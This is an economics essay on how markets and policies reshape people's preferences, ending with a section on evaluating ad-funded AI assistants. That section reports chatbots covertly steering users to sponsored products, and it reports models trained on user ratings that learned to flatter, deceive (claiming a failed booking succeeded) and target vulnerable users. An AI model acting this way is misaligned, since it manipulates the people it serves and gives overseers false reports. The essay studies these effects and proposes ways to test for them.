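Rewards can weaken other motives. Swiss citizens became less willing to host a nuclear waste facility when they were offered compensation. In a 1974 field experiment with 1,261 prospective American blood donors, people who had often given blood were substantially less likely to give again if offered money. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found such effects common. But these effects are a poor argument for replacing markets with bureaucracies, because Bowles reports similar effects from close supervision and imposed deadlines.

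Markets can also affect norms by changing who deals with whom. Suppose a share p of people cooperate, and each person has a share δ of their encounters with their own type and the rest with people drawn at random. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability δ + (1 − δ)p. If half the population cooperates and δ is 0.4, the probability is 0.7. In an anonymous market, δ is 0 and the probability falls to 0.5, so cooperators benefit less and fewer people copy them.

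People also copy whatever is common. In Bowles's model, the mix of two traits, x and y, stops changing when

ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = b_y − b_x.

Here p is the share of people with trait x, and b_x and b_y are the average payoffs to each trait. Conformity has strength σ and favours x once p exceeds k, and α is the weight people give to conformity instead of payoffs. If α and k are ½, σ is 1 and 80% of traders are honest, the left side is 0.3, so honesty can survive even though it pays 0.3 less than cheating. Conformity can also preserve harmful norms, and Bowles mentions blood revenge as a norm that has long outlived any benefit. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a norm serves people well just because it has survived.

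### Telling influence from selection

People who make their own decisions at work tend to value independence at home and in their children. Their jobs may have taught them this, or independent people may have looked for such jobs. Melvin Kohn and his colleagues followed workers over time and found both effects. Robert Karasek had a better comparison because many Swedish employers redesigned jobs between 1968 and 1974. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. The pattern was significant in eight of the nine groups.

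The evidence on schools is weaker. Two American studies from the 1970s found that teachers and employers favoured the same traits, such as punctuality and dependability, and marked down people whose peers called them creative or independent. Bowles points out that nobody knows whether schools produce the traits they reward.

Researchers have studied markets as a whole by running the same games in very different societies. *Economic behavior in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, 2005) describes ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the money. The lowest came from the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. Students in Los Angeles offered 48% under the same protocol, so the method does not explain the gap. Sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict offers once the researchers allowed for differences between societies. According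 to *In Search of Homo Economicus*, another report on the project, cooperation was greater in societies with more market exchange and in those where livelihoods depended more on cooperation.

A second round used a more exact measure of market exchange, the share of a household's calories that it buys instead of growing, hunting or fishing. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich 2010) reports results from 2,148 people in 15 populations, from the Hadza of Tanzania, who bought none of their food, to townspeople in Ghana and Missouri, who bought all of it. People in communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their calories offered about 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the money. The researchers adjusted for income, education, religion and other characteristics.

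These results contradict the idea that markets simply make people selfish, but they don't establish that markets make people fair. Communities whose members already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade, and Henrich and his co-authors think that markets and norms of fairness developed together. The analysis of each game used only 16 to 30 community averages. As Henrich notes elsewhere, the games also concern cash and strangers, so a low offer may reflect loyalty to family and neighbours.

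Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem but seem to give the opposite result. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, found that anonymity made people less socially minded, and that market competition encouraged opportunism and reduced their concern for others. But the two kinds of study make different comparisons. Carpenter's participants already lived in a society where people trade with strangers every day. Competition may briefly make such people less generous, while generations of trade may teach a community to deal fairly with outsiders it would once have avoided.

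An experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer comes closer to testing for a lasting change. Groups of five decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Some first played a version whose rules made generous contributions profitable, while others played one in which they had to choose between their own interests and the group's. All then played the second version. Among groups that had been allowed to talk, those who had started with the profitable version contributed less than the others and reported thinking less about fairness, apparently because the earlier incentives had not required them to practice doing so. The effect carried over to a new situation, but only for seven rounds of a game.

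Germany's division provides a longer test. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007) that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even allowing for what each stood to gain. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived longest under communism, and the economists estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear. Selection is a smaller problem here because armies drew the border, but millions of people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been most likely to leave. East Germany also had communist schools and propaganda, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of economic institutions.

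### The efficiency theorem when people foresee their tastes

The standard theorem about welfare in competitive markets takes preferences as given. Albert and Hahnel show that it still holds when people come to want whatever the market supplies, as long as they foresee how their choices will change them.

In their model, each person chooses what to consume and what work to do over her whole life. What she does in one period changes her characteristics, which determine how much she enjoys her activities later. Her well-being depends on her satisfaction in every period. Suppose a woman would get 3 units of satisfaction a year from watching television this year and next, a total of 6. Music lessons would give her only 1 this year but would raise what she gets from concerts next year from 2 to 7, for a total of 8. The lessons change her taste for concerts, but the life that includes them is better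 for her both before and after the change.

The usual proof then works with whole lives in place of goods. Under the other standard assumptions, nobody can have a better life unless someone else has a worse one. Gintis thought that an economy with endogenous preferences might need a central planning board to choose among several possible market outcomes. Albert and Hahnel reply that all of these outcomes would be efficient, although one might be much fairer than another.

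They admit that changing tastes make it harder to prove that supply and demand can balance. The proof assumes that people respond smoothly to prices. But a few music lessons may be worth little to a student, while a full course lets them enjoy concerts for life. If a student wants either 100 lessons or none and the teacher can give only 50, no price will make demand equal supply. The problem is smaller in a large town, where half the students might take the full course and the other half none.

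The assumption of foresight is demanding, as Pollak's smoker shows. Adding satisfaction across changing tastes also requires a common scale, as the moving standard does. Even perfect foresight would not be enough if prices were wrong. When the price of petrol leaves out the damage from pollution, a far-sighted household has reason to cultivate a taste for driving. It would then pollute more than a household that had not planned ahead.

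The theorem also assumes that people affect each other only through prices. Bowles denies that this holds for tastes. Someone who becomes more honest benefits everyone who deals with her, and someone who takes up smoking harms people nearby, but no contract covers either effect. He calls the result the cultural equivalent of a market failure. More complete contracts may even make the failure worse. In experiments where "firms" paid "workers" more than they had to, the workers responded with extra effort, but their effort fell when the firms could monitor and fine them for shirking.

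### Defending markets without fixed preferences

The economist Viktor Vanberg works in the German ordoliberal tradition, which studies the rules that keep markets and politics competitive. He would judge institutions by whether people agree to them. He argues that people can only choose by the preferences they have now, so their choices need only be voluntary and informed, even though those preferences will change. This test avoids comparing satisfaction under different tastes. But the children whose schools prepared them for jobs at the mill may know all about the mill and freely accept the work, so their agreement is weak evidence in favour of the schools.

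Von Weizsäcker defends markets as a way for societies to change. If people prefer what they are used to, a majority may vote against something they would come to enjoy. A firm with a new product needs only a few willing customers, and others can follow once they have seen it. Smartphones spread this way, without a majority vote. He adds that the competition among influences he requires depends on open public debate as well as markets.

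This is an advantage of markets, but it helps harmful novelties as much as useful ones. Some improvements also require a collective decision. For example, no firm could have created Ljubljana's car-free centre by selling it to residents one at a time.

### A carbon tax that changes tastes

Mattauch and Hepburn think that climate policy needs a different kind of evaluation because it lasts long enough to change what whole populations want. Cities influence how their residents like to travel, schools can influence what children like to eat, and status symbols change. Leisure was a status symbol for the rich in the nineteenth century, while many people now work longer hours to pay for things that impress others.

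An invented example shows how this affects a carbon tax. Suppose drivers who already emit Q units value emitting one more at 10 − Q, after fuel costs, and that the extra unit does damage worth Q + 2. Without a tax, they emit 10 units. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the damage done by the last unit emitted, which here means a tax of 6, at which drivers emit 4 units.

Now suppose that a new railway gradually makes people care less about driving, and they value another unit at only 8 − Q. The right tax depends on whose tastes the evaluator uses:

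| | Earlier tastes | Later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best level of emissions | 4 | 3 |
| Tax that achieves it after the change in tastes | 4 | 5 |
| Cost to drivers of cutting emissions from 10 to 4 | 18 | 6 |

By either standard, the old tax of 6 is now too high. The policy costs three times as much by drivers' earlier tastes as by their later ones, because they give up six units that they once valued at 3 each on average and now value at 1. Tastes could also move the other way. If the tax made people feel they had paid for the right to pollute, and they came to value another unit at 12 − Q, the right tax by their later tastes would be 7.

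Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argued in 2022 that cost-benefit analysis is unsuited to such large and lasting changes, partly because preferences depend on the policy. But in the example, cutting emissions from 10 to 4 avoids damage worth 54, far more than the loss of 18 by the earlier tastes or 6 by the later ones. The evaluator can therefore recommend the cut without choosing between the tastes. If the cut avoided damage worth only 10, it would fail by the earlier tastes and pass by the later ones, and the objection would be decisive.

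Stern and his co-authors prefer other rules, such as precaution against the worst risks. A government might, for instance, set a limit on warming and look for the cheapest way to stay within it. But Mattauch and Hepburn point out that the cheapest way also depends on tastes, since the cost includes the consumption people give up. They compare a city built around electric cars with one built around walking, cycling and public transport, both running on renewable energy. Both cities would meet the limit but differ in privacy, comfort, health and social contact, and residents of each would probably come to like its way of getting around.

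### Comparing institutions from the inside

Even if the residents of each city prefer their own, both groups presumably dislike asthma and road deaths, so a planner can compare the cities on these points without deciding whose taste in transport is better. Mattauch and Hepburn similarly conclude that measures of people's well-being, or of their more fundamental preferences, may be a better guide than their preferences for particular goods.

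The planner can also ask people who have lived in both a railway city and a car city. Those who choose to move may have unusual tastes, so it is better to study people whose employers relocated them. If people adapt equally well in both directions, their preferences give no reason to favour either city. But if those who move to the railway city come to prefer it, while those who move to the car city still want to go back after ten years, that counts in favour of the railway.

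But the planner can't learn from a few hundred movers what would happen if the whole city changed. In the East African societies that Robert Edgerton studied, herders valued independence more than farmers did, but farmers who lived in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in farming tribes. People seem to absorb their neighbours' tastes as well as tastes that suit their own work. A commuter who still misses her car when all her neighbours drive might miss it less in a city where hardly anyone drove. If the planner can't find out in advance, she has a reason to start with the system that is easier to reverse, such as bus lanes, which the city can turn back into ordinary road if people still dislike them after several years.

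## Evaluate a commercial AI assistant that influences its users

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can tailor its influence to each user and change that person's tastes within minutes, whereas a new railway changes a whole city's tastes over many years. If a seller pays the assistant's owner, the assistant's advice may be meant to sell that seller's products.

### Approval, retention and purchases

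Suppose a woman asks an assistant about her scratched frying pan. The assistant says the pan is dangerous and recommends a new one for 80. She buys it, rates the answer highly and comes back the following week. The company records a sale and a satisfied, returning user, and would do so whether or not the old pan was dangerous.

Her rating reflects what she believed after the conversation, so she could have rated a false warning as highly as a true one. She may have returned because the advice was good, or because the assistant stores her earlier chats and she would have to start again elsewhere. Her purchase shows that, once she had heard the warning, she preferred the new pan to the 80 she paid for it.

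Companies use such figures as evidence. OpenAI reported that the share of people who dismiss its ChatGPT ads had halved since launch, and that ads had not measurably changed how people use the app, according to the marketing agency Noble Studios. The ads may have become more relevant, but people may also have stopped bothering to dismiss them, and those who disliked them most may have moved to a plan without ads.

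Ratings can even favour ads that people don't notice. *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a set of test conversations for comparing ads in chatbot answers. People judge which version reads more smoothly and, separately, in which version the ad is easier to notice. Separating these judgements is sensible because a company that improved only the first score might do so by hiding its ads.

### Ads beside the answers

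ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (5 October 2026). Users of the Free and low-cost Go plans may see ads, while subscribers to the more expensive plans do not. Until now the ads have appeared below ChatGPT's answers, but the post announces a test of visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation*, OpenAI will label these ads and keep them separate from the image, and it says advertising won't influence ChatGPT's responses.

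According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, a language model called the orchestrator summarizes the conversation and retrieves ads that might suit it. OpenAI has trained it to assess an ad's value to the user first, and only then its value to the advertiser. Advertisers bid against each other, but a lower bid can win if the product seems more relevant. The orchestrator runs separately from the system that writes the answers.

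An ad in ChatGPT may be unrelated to what the user is asking about. OpenAI's head of advertising products gave the example of someone who has mentioned wanting to hike in Yosemite and might see an ad for discounted hiking shoes days later, while getting help with a work email. This depends on whether the system may use earlier chats. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026) reported that it used them by default when the ads launched in the United States in February. In August, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) described terms under which users must first opt in. OpenAI says the rules vary by country and by the user's settings.

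*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists other companies' official positions as of May. Microsoft also showed ads separately from its assistant's answers, Google put ads in its AI search, and Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads and sponsored recommendations.

OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." If that is true, a shoe company can't pay for a favourable sentence in an answer. But an ad below an honest answer can still influence the user by making her discontented with her shoes, as a magazine ad can. It may work better than the magazine ad because it appears just after she has received advice she trusts, and because the system may know what she told ChatGPT last week.

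The claim also rests on the company's own account. There is some outside evidence about who sees the ads, which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, published by the Brookings Institution. They and Ro Encarnación earlier created 91 simulated accounts to study the ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that lower-income users were more likely to see ads and that most ads were for consumer goods. This matters for fairness because people who can't afford a subscription receive more of whatever influence the ads have.

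Testing whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of the ads requires more than knowing who sees them. A researcher could ask it the same shopping questions every week and record which brands it recommends. If brands gained more recommendations after they began to advertise than similar brands that did not advertise, the ads would probably be influencing the answers. The researcher would have to rule out other reasons for a brand's rise, such as a new product that reviewers liked.

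Simulated accounts could run this test, but they can't show whether ads are good for people, because no real person is using the product. OpenAI has begun working with measurement firms on experiments that compare regions to find out whether its ads cause extra sales. The early results it has shared concern what advertisers gain. For example, 93% of the visitors that ChatGPT's ads sent to one leather goods company were new to it. Some may have come from rival shops, so the figure does not show how much new demand the ads created.

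### Persuasion within the answers

An ad is harder to distinguish from an answer when users can have a conversation with the ad. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. ChatGPT's own answers may remain independent, but the user is now receiving answers from the seller.

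Language models will also promote products in their ordinary answers if their operator tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a soft nudge, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The test did not show whether people would follow the advice.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and chose one to receive. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the titles to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were, on average, no better or worse than the rest.

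One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Another used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For a third group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. A fourth group used the same persuading chatbot but received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

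After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them decide again.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
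| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot, concealed | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The second column is an average score. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and each of the others scored the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuading chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

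The neutral chatbot did not significantly outperform search, so conversation alone made little difference. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. The label lowered that share by less than 6 points, which could be due to chance. The label comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks later in a separate study.

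The chatbots praised the sponsored books and linked them to what the reader had said she liked. They also undersold the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them in a few flat words. In the openly persuading version, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had expressed doubts about the others. Outright false claims were rare. The study can't establish how much each tactic contributed, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. But the pattern suggests why the label helped so little. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside one book may discount the praise for it without realizing that the chatbot has also talked down the other four.

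*Just Ask for a Table* reports that a thirty-token prompt from the user defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models (a token is a word or part of one). A table might help readers too, because it gives every book the same columns, but the chatbot would still decide what to put in them.

### The book choices under each standard

By the earlier-tastes standard, many of the readers the chatbot redirected probably lost something, since they would otherwise have chosen another book. Suppose a reader values five books at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1. Left alone, she takes the first. If the chatbot persuades her to take one of the other four at random, she loses $2.50 on average. But if she values all five at between 80 and 90 cents, she loses at most 10 cents.

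The researchers did not ask people to value the books beforehand, so we can't calculate the loss. But roughly two thirds of the participants in every group took the $1 offer, including in the search group, whose members had mostly chosen for themselves. For most people, then, even a book they had freely chosen was worth less than a dollar, so they can't have lost much by getting a different one.

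The offer is weaker evidence on the later-tastes standard than it first appears. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept their book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction, because people who did not want their book would have given it up. They may be right, but readers who hardly cared which of five similar books they got would also follow the chatbot and then keep the book at the usual rate. The offer also compares a book with a dollar, while the later-tastes standard requires comparing the sponsored book with the one the reader would otherwise have chosen. Offering to swap the two books would have tested that preference directly.

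Without values from before and after the conversation, an evaluator can apply neither the agreement rule nor the moving standard.

Correcting people's preferences gives a clearer result. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, people with accurate and even-handed information about all the books would have chosen a sponsored one about 20% of the time. With the persuading chatbot, they did so 61% of the time. Some people may have learned something true and useful about a sponsored book, but the chatbot withheld equally useful facts about the others. As a group, people made worse-informed choices than they could have, although we can't tell which of them would have chosen differently.

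The second decision is close to a test of whether people are better off, as judged by themselves after disclosure. Only about 35% had initially kept their book, so the 5-point fall, which Salvi and colleagues call modest, means that about one in seven of them gave it up, net of anyone who changed in the other direction. If all of these people had sponsored books, and people initially kept sponsored books as often as other books, nearly a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book gave it up.

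Much of this reaction may have little to do with persuasion. The share keeping their book also fell by 3.2 points among people who had used the neutral chatbot, although far fewer of them had chosen a sponsored book. They may have disliked learning that a chatbot had favoured any books. The fall was no smaller among people who had seen the labels, so either they had not understood from the labels what the chatbot was doing, or they were reacting to a debriefing that described the experiment as a study of manipulation.

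There is almost no harm under the opportunity criterion, because everyone remained free to choose another book and no price rose. A defender of the criterion could still object to the false claims and the chatbot's concealed purpose, since Sugden requires sellers not to deceive.

We can't judge the result by experienced utility, because we don't know whether participants would have enjoyed reading their books. The researchers found after the study ended that they could not deliver the e-books, and paid people the price of their book instead. The choices are still informative, because participants believed they would get the books. They rated the chatbots more highly than the search page, but were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have concluded that the chatbots served readers better.

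The experiment also provides little evidence about total demand, because everyone chose exactly one book and each extra choice of a sponsored title replaced a choice of another. The researchers had expected the chatbots to make more people keep their book, but found no significant increase. The effect could be different for an assistant that persuades someone to buy an additional book, one that advises on mortgages, or one that talks to the same person every day for a year.

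### A reward the assistant can influence

The researchers had to tell the models to persuade people. An assistant could also learn to influence its users without being told to, if its developer trains it on their approval.

Developers often train language models with a reward, a score that makes the kinds of answer that earned it more likely in future. Suppose the reward is the user's rating. Write θₜ for her preferences in conversation t, and R(aₜ, θₜ) for the rating she gives answer aₜ when she has those preferences. Over T conversations, the total reward is

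R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(a_T, θ_T).

If θ never changes, training can raise the total only by giving her answers she likes better. But if an answer affects her later preferences, training can also raise the total by making her easier to please.

For example, suppose a user at first rates frank answers at 6 and flattering ones at 3. After one flattering conversation she gets used to praise, and from then on she would rate flattering answers at 9 and frank ones at 4. Over ten conversations, the totals are:

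| | Always frank | Always flattering |
|---|---|---|
| By her earlier tastes | 60 | 30 |
| By her later tastes | 40 | 90 |
| By the tastes she has at the time | 60 | 84 |

Training on her ratings uses the moving standard in the last row, so it favours flattery, which she would have rejected at the start. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it or the model having a plan to change her.

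Micah Carroll and co-authors formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They noted that standard training methods assume people's preferences stay fixed, and compared eight objectives a developer could use when preferences change. Several match standards economists would recognize, such as judging by initial preferences, final preferences, or those held at each moment. They found that every objective either encouraged influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be useful.

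One of the eight is to consider only the immediate reward. This works in the example because the first flattering answer earns 3 and a frank one earns 6, so the assistant learns to answer frankly and never reaches the later 9s. It fails if the assistant can change what she wants before she gives her first rating. The book experiment suggests that one short conversation may be enough to do that, at least for small purchases.

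In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings, for instance by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while treating other users properly. Extra safety training and automatic filters helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

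The users were simulated, so we can't infer from the study how many real people are vulnerable or how they would respond. But it shows why an average rating is a poor safeguard. Suppose manipulation raises the ratings of 2% of users from 6 to 10 and leaves the rest at 6. The company sees a slight improvement in the average, from 6 to 6.08.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The episode shows that training for approval can produce a worse assistant. However, users may have liked flattery all along, in which case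 the update exploited their tastes without changing them.

Advertising adds another reward. OpenAI measures purchases and sign-ups that follow an ad, and says this helps it match ads to people and build systems accountable to "real outcomes". A purchase is a real outcome for the seller, but if the ad created the want, a system that learns from purchases will show more such ads and record each sale as evidence of a good match. OpenAI says its ad system puts value to the user first. That would prevent this problem only if OpenAI can measure that value independently of what users click on and buy.

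### A feasible evaluation

OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wants the company's advertising to be judged by whether it helps people get things done, AdExchanger reports. A researcher could test this with an ordinary product, such as headphones costing about $40.

Before anyone talks to an assistant, participants would say what they need, rank ten pairs of headphones and state the most they would pay for each. To encourage honest answers, the researcher could later draw a random pair and price for some participants, and sell them that pair at that price if they had said they would pay it. Answering these questions may fix people's preferences, so a quarter of the participants should skip them. If that group later chooses differently from the rest, the questions affected people's choices.

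Two weeks later, the researcher would randomly choose one of the ten pairs as the sponsored product and divide the participants into three groups. One would use an assistant with no commercial instructions. Another would use the same assistant with a labelled ad below its answers. The third would use an assistant that promotes the sponsored pair within its answers, also with a label. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the ad below the answers, and comparing the first and third would measure the effect of persuasion within the answers. Participants would then choose a pair, pay part of the price from money the researcher had given them, and receive it.

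The researcher could also measure the assistant's influence in money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, did this for AI systems that shop for people. They added a sales phrase such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two matched products, then raised its price until the AI chose it only half the time. With each of six kinds of phrase, the AI chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the premium that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With human participants, the researcher could vary the sponsored pair's price and measure how much more people will pay for it after the conversation. This would distinguish a chatbot that tips a choice between equally good headphones from one that leads people to overpay by $10. It would also avoid the main weakness of the single $1 offer in the book experiment.

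Disclosure should come in stages. First, the researcher would give a random half of each group a plain table of facts about all ten pairs, without mentioning sponsorship, and let them exchange the pair they chose. Everyone would then learn which pair was sponsored and how the assistant had promoted it, and could make an exchange at that point. People who switch after seeing the table probably lacked information, while those who switch only after learning about the sponsor may object to the method or distrust everything the assistant told them.

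After three months, the researcher would offer everyone a free exchange for the pair they had ranked first at the start. Some people will accept just to get a new pair, so the researcher would have to compare the groups. Suppose 20% of people chose the sponsored pair with the neutral assistant and 50% did so with the promoting one. Suppose also that 10% of the first group and 22% of the second later accept the exchange. The promoting assistant redirected about 30 people in every 100, and about 12 of them would now rather have their original favourite. The other 18 may have come to prefer the sponsored pair or may not care. Comparing their stated values from before the conversation with those after three months would help to distinguish these two possibilities. The researcher could also sample people's feelings during the day, as suggested for the phone campaign.

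This study would not be very expensive. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points requires about 1,500 people in each group, if about 35% of people would otherwise keep the product. Headphones for 4,500 people would cost $180,000. ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion a year by August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). At that rate, they bring in $180,000 in under two hours.

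A study of one purchase would miss influence that builds up over months of conversation. To measure that influence, the company could show no ads to a random sample of new users from their first day, as Facebook did for nine years. It should then compare their spending, wants and satisfaction with those of new users who see ads. OpenAI could make the same comparison in its regional experiments on sales, to learn what happened to buyers as well as advertisers.

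Averages may still hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a group of 1,500 contains only about 30 of them. The researcher should recruit extra people who may be easier to influence, such as those who are lonely or in debt, and report their results separately. Independent reviewers should also read a sample of conversations, with the participants' consent, and look for signs that the assistant treated these people differently.
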